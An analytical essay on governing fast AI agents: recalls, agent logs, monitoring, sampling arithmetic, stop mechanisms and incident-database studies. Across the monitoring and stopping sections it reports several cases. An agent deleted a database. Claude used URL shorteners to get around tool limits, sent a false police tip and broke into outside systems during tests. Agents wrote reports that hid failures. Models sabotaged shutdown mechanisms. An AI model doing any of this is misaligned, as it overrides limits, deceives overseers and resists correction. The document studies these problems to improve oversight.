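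### Waymo and the school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must usually wait. In 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for buses and then drove past them anyway. Waymo's account of the early events appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

- **Mid-September 2025:** Waymo sends most of its fleet an update that changes how the cars predict what others on the road will do. Some cars now wrongly conclude that they are blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way.
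- **22 September:** Waymo's own monitoring picks up a car that slows to 5 mph and passes a bus too early. Only later does the company recognise this as the first known case of the new fault.
- **October:** Waymo's engineers notice that such events have become more frequent, find the cause and write a correction.
- **30 October:** Waymo decides to send out the correction without waiting for its next regular update.
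- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars.
- **10 December:** Waymo files a recall for the fault, which it says it has already fixed.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report (Michigan Public, 2025). The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, 2025). School districts also documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin incident, the car set off again while a student was crossing the street.

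Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to install the correction across its fleet. It spent 38 days recognising the fault, writing the correction and deciding to release it early, then 18 days installing it in stages. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles over those 56 days. The recall came three weeks after the update, so it recorded the correction but did not cause it. The investigation may have hastened the update, but Waymo credits its engineers' own analysis.

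The update may not have solved the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the earlier remedy worked. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete. It is keeping the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

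At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account, based partly on video, is from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, so other drivers were also breaking the law.

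In this case, a person could have kept the car stopped but gave it the wrong answer. Waymo would need to change more than the driving software to prevent a repeat. It might give its assistants a better view, train them differently, or have the car stay stopped whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to take a simpler precaution and stop operating when pupils are usually picked up and dropped off. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m. as pupils were boarding, so at least some Waymo cars were still running at that time. A pause during those hours would have protected pupils from Waymo's cars whether the cause was the old fault, a new one or a remote assistant's mistake. It would also have taken the service away from people travelling to work or school.

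The problem lasted at least 16 weeks from the first known event, twice as long as Waymo's recall report suggests. An agent's provider could make the same mistake if it treated the release of a fix as the end of a failure. To avoid this, it would need to keep measuring the failure rate after the release and be ready to restrict the agent if the rate did not fall.

### When nobody is at the wheel

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 automation, which means they do all the driving within set areas and conditions. They must also handle their own failures, including by stopping safely, without relying on a person to take over. A passenger may be able to ask the car to pull over, but cannot supervise every decision about a pedestrian or a bus. The people in most danger are often outside the car and have no control over it.

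The safety of driverless cars depends first on their design and automatic responses, and then on how quickly the company corrects the fleet. Choosing the right automatic response is hard. Cruise's car and Waymo's cars both moved when they should have stayed still, because their designers wanted them to avoid obstructing traffic. If an AI agent is halfway through moving a company's records, stopping at once might leave the data in a mess, while carrying on might destroy it. The provider has to work out which is safer before the agent starts.

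Driverless cars are easier to correct than most agents would be, because of both the law and the nature of the product. Cruise needed a permit, so California could keep its cars off the road without first proving exactly what was wrong with the software, whereas a provider can release a coding or office agent without such a permit. Waymo owns every car affected by its recall and knew which software each one was running, but a provider whose customers run its agent on their own servers may not know which version each customer is using.

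Dangerous driving also tends to have witnesses. The bus in Austin had cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district could check the footage against a clear traffic law. The crash order works partly because police, passengers and other drivers can contradict a company that leaves something out of its report. When an AI agent rejects a good job applicant or copies a private file, there may be no outside record, and people may disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong.

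Waymo writes the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it could investigate the fault and install a correction without another company's agreement. In the PocketOS case, the agent, the model and the interface came from three different companies, and no single company controlled all three parts.

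## Can logs and monitoring reveal an agent's failures?

An AI agent's log may be the only evidence of what it did. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but lets the provider decide most of what they contain, so whether a log reveals a failure depends largely on what the provider chooses to record and whether anyone reads it.

### What a usable record contains

An investigator has to work out what an agent did, what instructions it had and who gave it the power to act. The table applies these questions to the PocketOS case, in which a coding agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

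| Contents of the record | What an investigator could learn about the deletion |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the provider, the deployer and the user | Whether anyone had told the agent not to delete data |
| Versions of the model and tools | Which software to run again to reproduce the failure |
| Each tool call and its result | How the agent searched for a credential, what command it sent and what Railway's system returned |
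| Permissions | Whether the access token covered deletion, and who had issued it |
| Approvals | Whether a person had agreed to the command |
| Identity | Which agent used the token, and on whose behalf |
| Links to other agents | Whether another agent had passed on the task or received the result |

Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have recorded only part of this. To join their records, the companies would need every call to include an identifier for the agent and its task. Without one, the host can tell from its log only that somebody used a valid token. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when it detected an intrusion but could not tell whose agents were behind it.

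An agent's own account is unreliable, so the software around it should write the record. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The PocketOS agent's written confession, which gave Crane's article its title, may therefore be inaccurate too. Agents also misstate what a tool returned, or describe tools that do not exist. An investigator who has the tool's actual output can use it to check the agent's account.

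In a log, the result of a tool call can matter as much as the call itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A log of only the requested addresses would show the short links but not the pages they led to.

Some failures appear only in a sequence of actions. Henri Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, describes an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless on its own, but an agent that does all three in a row may be stealing the data and removing the evidence. Sirkkavaara, who develops an open-source logging tool, therefore wants a record of every consequential action, including whether the system allowed it, refused it or sent it to a person, and why.

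Sirkkavaara also wants logs that reveal tampering. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This exposes an edit that leaves the later fingerprints unchanged, but a provider with the only copy could recalculate the whole chain. To detect that, an outsider would have to keep a recent fingerprint for comparison. The chain also can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

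Replying to Sirkkavaara's post, Remy Wehrung objects that a record of an agent's actions draws attention away from the more important question of why anyone gave it permission to read, export and delete the same data. Sirkkavaara answers that without such a record, outsiders have only the deployer's word that the permissions were sensible. A log can address both concerns if it also records who granted each permission and for what task.

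### Standards for agent logs

The AI Act relies on technical standards to turn its general requirements into detailed ones, but it is unclear how far these standards will cover agents' individual actions. In a forum exchange in spring 2026, Sirkkavaara judged that the European standards in preparation still dealt with models, and asked to hear of any that dealt with actions. Wehrung replied only that harmonised standards were still being developed. This exchange is weak evidence, and Sirkkavaara has a product that fills the supposed gap. But Sirkkavaara also reports that deployers raise a real practical question, which is whether assessors will want records for each action, each session or each day.

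AI companies have published their own logging designs. Some describe detailed internal logs for engineers, while others propose a simpler ledger of actions that the user can read. Detailed logs may contain customers' private data and the passwords an agent used, which makes them worth stealing. A common format would help an authority compare providers. Without one, a provider might count a web search as a single action while another counts every page it opened, so their failure rates per action would not be comparable.

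### Finding the failure in the log

A log preserves evidence of a failure, but a person or a program has to look for it. Anthropic had the record of one failure for ten weeks before finding it. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The page included no description, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area and submitted the form.

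*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Understanding this failure required a log that included those instructions. A provider that read only the false tip might conclude that the model had ignored its instructions and miss the gap in them.

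Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and published its report two days later. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". By these dates, the delay was 81 days, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip for the first 72.

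Outside complaints could not have shortened the delay. The tip had gone to spam, so the police did not know it existed until Anthropic told them. Even a detective who read it would probably have blamed a confused or malicious person. Complaints work when somebody notices the harm and can connect it to an agent, as Crane did at PocketOS. They don't help when an applicant never learns why they were rejected, or when a company doesn't notice that an agent has copied its files because the files are unchanged.

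Automatic alerts are faster, because a program checks each action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that checks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the monitoring triggers a stop without waiting for someone to react.

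An alert finds only the kinds of failure it was built to recognise. This classifier would probably have let the false tip through, because the model was supposed to be online and had filled in an ordinary form. Making an alert more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is a failure and the program wrongly flags one harmless action in 100, staff will face about 100 false alarms for every real failure, and may stop reading the alerts closely. Bot Mutiny reports that after the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

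A provider can also search its stored logs for a known kind of failure, but the search has to cover all the relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins to outside organisations' systems. The company had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Those transcripts, found in August, contained a fourth break-in from January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months.

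Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe. Finding four known cases again is a weak test of the search, because one that caught only 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 = 0.24).

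Other failures build up from actions that each look normal. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found popular drinks and kept the machine stocked, but it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A reviewer who saw one discounted sale might have thought it good customer service, but the month's accounts showed that the business had lost money.

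### What sampling costs

A provider that cannot check everything can have people review a random sample of an agent's actions. If reviewers look at a share s of the actions and recognise a failure with probability d when they see one, they catch each failure with probability s × d. The probability that the nth failure is the first they catch is (1 − s × d)^(n − 1) × (s × d). The average value of n is 1 / (s × d), just as it takes six throws of a die, on average, to get a six.

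With s = 1% and d = 0.8, reviewers catch each failure with probability 0.008. On average, the first failure they catch is the 125th. They have an even chance of catching one within the first 87 failures, but a 5% chance of missing all of the first 373.

The agent's speed determines how long detection takes, but not how many failures happen first. If one action in 10,000 is a failure, 125 failures correspond to 1.25 million actions. An agent that acts 100 times a second reaches that total in about 3.5 hours, while one that acts 100 times a day needs about 34 years.

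An agent's speed also determines the reviewers' workload. Reviewing 1 percent of 100 actions a second means one review every second, or 86,400 a day. If each review takes a minute, the provider needs 180 people working eight-hour days. The slow agent requires one review a day.

The provider of a fast agent therefore has to automate most of this work. The table shows how the result changes with the share of actions reviewed and the chance of recognising a failure, again assuming one failure in 10,000 actions.

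| Share reviewed | Chance of recognising a failure | Average failures up to the first catch | Time at 100 actions a second | Time at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 500 | 14 hours | 137 years |
| 1% | 0.8 | 125 | 3.5 hours | 34 years |
| 10% | 0.8 | 12.5 | 21 minutes | 3.4 years |
| 100% | 0.2 | 5 | 8 minutes | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 minutes | 4 months |

A program that checks every action and recognises only a fifth of failures does much better than people who carefully review 1 percent of actions, but only if it has some chance of recognising every kind of failure. If it always recognises accidental deletions but never invented testimony, it will not find a false tip however many the agent sends. People reading a random sample might find one, so a small amount of human review can still reveal what the program misses.

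People may recognise far fewer than 80 percent of an agent's failures, too. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A provider could measure d by planting known failures in the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

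The calculation assumes that the provider samples at random. Sampling riskier actions instead, such as payments and deletions, works better if most failures are among them. It works worse if the failure is in an action that nobody thought was risky, which may have been true of the Philadelphia form.

It also assumes that failures are independent, which they often are not. A bad update can cause a thousand similar failures in an hour, and a reviewer who accepts one of them will probably accept the next. A single catch may also not be enough to alert the provider. Waymo, for example, did not at first recognise its earliest school bus case as a new fault. If a provider waits for three catches before it suspects a pattern, the average number of failures before that point rises from 125 to 375.

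Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers look at each sampled action immediately. If reviews run a day behind, an agent that acts 100 times a second adds 864 failures during that day, while one that acts 100 times a day will probably add none. The same arithmetic applies to harm that continues after detection.

### How often companies find failures first

The sampling formula shows what monitoring could achieve, but there is little public evidence of how well it works in practice. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for such evidence in the AI Incident Database. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records, excluding cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They used automated text analysis to look for signs that companies had done what EU and US frameworks recommend or require after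 release.

Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. In 77.1 percent of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act describes. But 57.5 percent involved some recall, suspension or removal of the system, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. If these figures are roughly right, companies are better at withdrawing a system after others expose a problem than at finding the problem themselves.

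The 77.1 percent is not a rate of lawbreaking, although Mumtaz and colleagues call it "non-compliance". Article 72 covers only high-risk systems and did not apply, even formally, until August 2026, and the incidents come from many countries. They also involve all kinds of AI, so they provide little evidence about agents in particular.

Keyword coding adds its own errors. If a news story about a wrongful arrest doesn't mention how the software company monitored its product, the study would find no evidence of monitoring, even if the company did plenty of it. A search for words like "suspension" could also pick up a story in which campaigners demanded a suspension and the company refused. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet compared their coding with experts' judgements. Perez's study of the same database found no stop in roughly 80 percent of cases. The two studies chose different incidents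 and counted different things, but such a wide gap suggests that the results depend heavily on definitions.

In the study, 87.5 percent of incidents that companies detected internally showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3 percent of those that outsiders detected. This comparison is partly circular because the coding used the method of detection as one sign of compliance. A company that found its own failure therefore scored well on monitoring almost by definition. The comparison cannot show that monitoring leads to better conduct in other respects.

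Public databases also omit most failures that monitoring catches in time, just as they omit early stops. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the share of incidents that outsiders detected. If companies had caught another 1,000 comparable failures without making them public, the share detected by companies would be 69 percent instead of 5. The study is better evidence about failures that became public, which monitoring had either missed or not led companies to correct in time.

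### Can outsiders check the monitoring?

A regulator cannot judge a provider's monitoring by the number of failures it reports, because a low number may mean either that the agent is safe or that the provider searched poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues consider occasional inspections inadequate for agents. Such inspections can miss failures, as any small sample can, and the provider usually knows far more than the regulator about which records to examine.

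Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The report's appendix on internal use covers both monitoring after the fact and measures that block actions before they happen. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the report's argument in October 2026.

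In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk from misalignment was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious reason to doubt that correction can be relied on, since a company will not correct a problem that its monitoring cannot detect.

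METR's view of the monitoring also depended on unpublished material. Anthropic had given it the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than a customer or regulator would have judged from the published text alone.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal report, so METR did not test the monitoring or search the logs for this purpose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

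Preparing records for outsiders can reveal failures before the outsiders read them. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts from its hacking tests, including the January break-in, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

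## How much control does a right to stop give over a fast agent?

Stopping an agent limits harm only if the harm lasts longer than it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and halt the agent. Better logs and alerts can help people notice problems sooner, but deciding and halting still take time.

### When a stop comes in time

Let D be how long the harm continues, and let n, d and h be the times someone needs to notice it, decide what to do and halt the agent. A stop helps only if

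n + d + h < D

If the harm builds up evenly, the stop prevents a share of 1 − (n + d + h) / D. The table applies this formula to three mistakes an agent might make, using invented times for an attentive overseer.

| Mistake | D | n | d | h | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the wrong account | 0.8 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second | None |
| Deleting a database | 1 minute | 25 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | One-sixth |
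| Sending false messages to customers | 24 hours | 5 hours | 55 minutes | 5 minutes | Three-quarters |

The payment finishes before the overseer notices anything. The overseer can save some of the database, but would lose all of it by looking away for ten seconds. This overseer would have been far too late to stop the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The message campaign leaves much more room for error, since an overseer who took twice as long at every step would still prevent half of it.

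Harm rarely builds up this evenly. A database that has lost five-sixths of its records may be useless, and if one of the messages reveals a customer's medical history, stopping the others does not help that customer. But short harms often repeat. If an agent pays the wrong account every ten minutes, each payment is too quick to interrupt, but a person who halts the agent after an hour prevents most of that day's losses.

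A monitor can also give warning before the harm begins. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of an agent's violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes a second, that is less than four seconds' notice, which is plenty for an automatic cut-off but hardly any for a person.

An agent's actions may continue after someone presses the stop button. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control these, and a halt at one can leave the others running. If the provider cuts off the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer blocks one tool, the program may try another. In the message campaign,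 an email service might still hold 2,000 scheduled messages when the overseer halts the agent, and it would send them. The condition is accurate only if h includes the time until these leftover actions end.

An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, both from 2025. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic scenarios the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 percent, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour.

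Resistance matters less if the stop works outside the model. A model can only request an action, and ordinary software then carries it out. Whoever controls that software can cancel the agent's passwords or close its connections, whatever the model writes. But the software must also check who is ordering the stop. Perez recounts a case in which an agent deleted its files and shut itself down because a stranger had changed a display name to match its owner's.

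### Overseers who miss the moment

Most of the delay in these examples comes from noticing and deciding, and people are unreliable at both. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green sorted the policies by their central requirement, then compared what they expect of people with published research on how people use algorithms.

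Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid most of these restrictions by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Another 14 rely on officials to use discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Most of the research that Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. They tend to follow inaccurate recommendations and reject accurate ones. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors.

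Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and help agencies justify using faulty algorithms. Green would have agencies show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The research mostly concerns people who receive a single prediction and have some time to consider it, but an overseer of a fast agent has less time and more to read. However, stopping an agent that is plainly out of control may take less skill than judging whether a risk score is accurate.

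There is still little direct evidence on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and much of the work they review concerns other kinds of automation or relies on developers' accounts of their own experience. They describe a problem they call approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission to continue so often that the user, who also wants the task finished, stops reading the requests closely.

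Overseers also lose track of what a system is doing when it rarely needs them. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a Sriwijaya Air flight that crashed in 2021. The automatic thrust control malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots failed to check the engine instruments. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover the aircraft. A reliable agent gives its overseer little practice, so n and d in the timing condition are likely to be longest when it finally fails.

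Even people who see a danger may not stop it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that training can help people act faster.

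Training does not always achieve this. Airline pilots know how to abandon a landing and are supposed to do so if the approach is unstable, but according to Perez they do it in only about 3 percent of such cases. They usually land safely anyway, which may teach them that the rule is too strict. Two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff made a similar choice when they let their test continue. Reacting faster would not have helped them unless they had also judged the warning signs differently.

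### The overseer who takes the blame

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combination meant to join the strengths of both can have weaknesses that neither has alone. A careful driver may stop watching the road once a computer is steering, while the computer's designers may leave the hardest situations to the driver.

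Crootof and colleagues offer a legal analysis, not an experiment. They distinguish nine roles that a person in such a system might have, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking responsibility and acting as a backup when the machine fails. Each role needs a different design. A backup needs clear alarms and practice at taking over, while a person who explains decisions to those affected needs time and access to the reasons. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the role first, then regulate the whole system around it, as lawmakers already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

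Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that Article 14 of the AI Act presumes almost superhuman abilities in one overseer, who must monitor the system, detect problems, interpret results, intervene and decide when to stop it. If the overseer cannot do all this, the requirement may give only the appearance of control.

The overseer may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) presents the work of Melanie Fink, a professor of European law who wrote a commentary on Article 14. Fink describes civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which Fink thinks sets them up for failure. Fink judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A stop button gives the overseer the authority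 to halt an agent, but someone watching 30 agents at once may not know what any of them is about to do.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Arizona failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her while the safety driver was watching a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure partly due to the system's design. The driver was careless, but Uber had assigned a task that people are known to do badly. If a company can pass the blame to its overseer, it has less reason to fix the agent or give the overseer better tools.

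Fink wants to keep people in the process. According to Leiden University, Fink thinks people are better at hearing those affected by a decision than at checking whether an algorithm is accurate, and warns that having an overseer does not justify weakening other safeguards.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied how often harmful systems in the AI Incident Database were stopped, and by whom. Of the database's 1,480 incidents up to May 2026, Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports on every incident and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

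| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by an infrastructure provider, such as a platform or cloud company | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, agencies, courts or infrastructure providers. The other 32 were built-in stops of the kind the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

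The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91 percent of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80 percent, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 percent. Much of the 80 percent agreement would be expected by chance, because most incidents involved no stop. Two coders who assigned the categories at random, but at the same rates as the models, would have agreed about 63 percent of the time.

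Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules fixed beforehand, and counted a stop where the evidence remained doubtful. Counting no stop in those cases would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 percent. Perez also rechecked 24 harder cases in which the models had agreed, and changed five. The main result does not depend on the disagreements, because the share without a stop is 82.6 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

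The number of incidents with a stop depends on how a stop is defined. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as one. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but under these rules the incident had no stop. This probably explains much of the difference between Perez's results and those of Mumtaz and colleagues, who found recalls, suspensions or removals in over half of their incidents, usually after the harm.

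The rule is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Arizona crash as a stop, although the pedestrian was already dead. The programme arguably still endangered other people, as did the mall's robots. Both companies acted too late if the harm is the collision, and both stopped it if the harm is the continued use of a dangerous machine. Many of the 209 stops by institutions may therefore be close to what the AI Act calls suspension or withdrawal, and they are weak evidence that anyone can interrupt an agent during a single run.

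### Why Perez would still build the stops

Built-in stops ended the harm in fewer than 3 percent of incidents, but Perez does not conclude that this favours relying on correction. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was possible but nobody had built the technology or created the legal authority to use it, so those incidents cannot show how well stops work.

Authority was the missing part in 506 of those cases and technology in 126. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but courts kept using it because no institution had the job of suspending it. The split depends heavily on one coding rule, which treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main obstacle was detecting such content could count many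 of these cases as technical.

The result is reversed for agents, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. A law that gives someone permission to stop an agent would therefore achieve little unless it also required companies to build the means to do so. But 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so there is very little evidence about agents like the one at PocketOS.

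Perez also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18 percent of incidents with ordinary AI tools, 23 percent with systems that assist a person's decision, and 32 percent with agents. This may not mean that agents in general are easier to stop, because two-thirds of the agent incidents involved physical harm, and permits and fleet ownership make driverless cars easier to stop than most agents. The models' classifications also matched less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it.

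No incident fell into Perez's category for harms that were impossible to stop even in principle. This is only partly reassuring, because a machine could in principle stop a harm that is too fast for any person. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. A better stop button for the driver probably would not have prevented the crash, but Perez classes it as a case of missing technology because a system that recognised the danger in time could have.

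The other incidents in which nobody stopped the system, about 340 of them, are a problem for Perez's argument because someone could have stopped it. Across all 1,213 incidents, a stop was available in 580, and people or machines used it in 238 of those, or 41 percent. The true share may be higher, since Perez counted doubtful cases as unused. Even so, building a stop and deciding who may use it does not ensure that anyone will use it.

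Perez accepts that some stops will fail and that no stop can recall a message or undo a completed payment. Perez therefore proposes requiring the capacity to stop an agent at several points, giving authorities the power to order its use, and preparing for the harm that stops don't prevent. Perez wants this framework "built before it is needed". The incident figures support that conclusion for harms that continue long enough for someone to intervene. For actions that take less than a second, they support automatic limits much more than human oversight.

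### Slow and repeated harm

A stop gives the most control when an agent keeps doing damage and nobody yet knows how to fix the fault. Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day, and its provider needs two weeks to find and correct the fault. If the agent keeps running during those two weeks, it will wrongly reject another 280 people. Suspending it on the first day prevents nearly all of those rejections.

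Several of the stops in Perez's data worked like this. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day, after it began posting racist and antisemitic messages. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration, acting on preliminary evidence, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. The grounding could not help the victims of those crashes, but it protected other passengers while Boeing changed the software.

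Stopping first also lets a provider take more care over the repair. A provider whose agent is still harming people has to choose between a quick fix that may fail and a slower one that allows more harm. Once the agent is off, the provider can test the correction properly, and delay mainly prolongs the loss of service. That loss can be serious if a hospital depends on the agent, and much less so if an employer can go back to reading applications by hand for two weeks.

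## How much harm can a fast agent do before correction arrives?

A simple estimate of the harm a faulty agent does before its provider corrects it multiplies four quantities:

harm = actions per unit of time × failure rate × loss per failure × correction delay

An agent that acts 100 times a second and fails once in 10,000 actions fails 36 times an hour. Each failure in the table costs an assumed €50, for example because the agent refunds the wrong customer.

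| Correction delay | Failures | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36 | €1,800 |
| 1 day | 864 | €43,200 |
| 15 days | 12,960 | €648,000 |
| 56 days | 48,384 | €2.4 million |

The AI Act's general limit for reporting a serious incident is 15 days, and Waymo took 56 days to install its school bus update. If an agent that fails about once in 10,000 actions acted only 100 times a day, it would fail about once every 100 days, and a correction that took 15 days would usually arrive before the second failure.

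Because the quantities multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm. A provider that can't find faults faster can slow the agent down or limit the harm each action can do.

### When failures are not steady

The estimate assumes that failures arrive evenly, that each does the same harm and that every loss is permanent. Suppose the agent fails only when it processes quarterly invoices, on one day in every 100. Its average failure rate may still be one in 10,000, but on that day it is one in 100, or 3,600 failures an hour. A correction two weeks later prevents none of the 86,400 failures in that batch, but it protects the next one. A burst like this is easier to notice than the same number of failures spread evenly over time.

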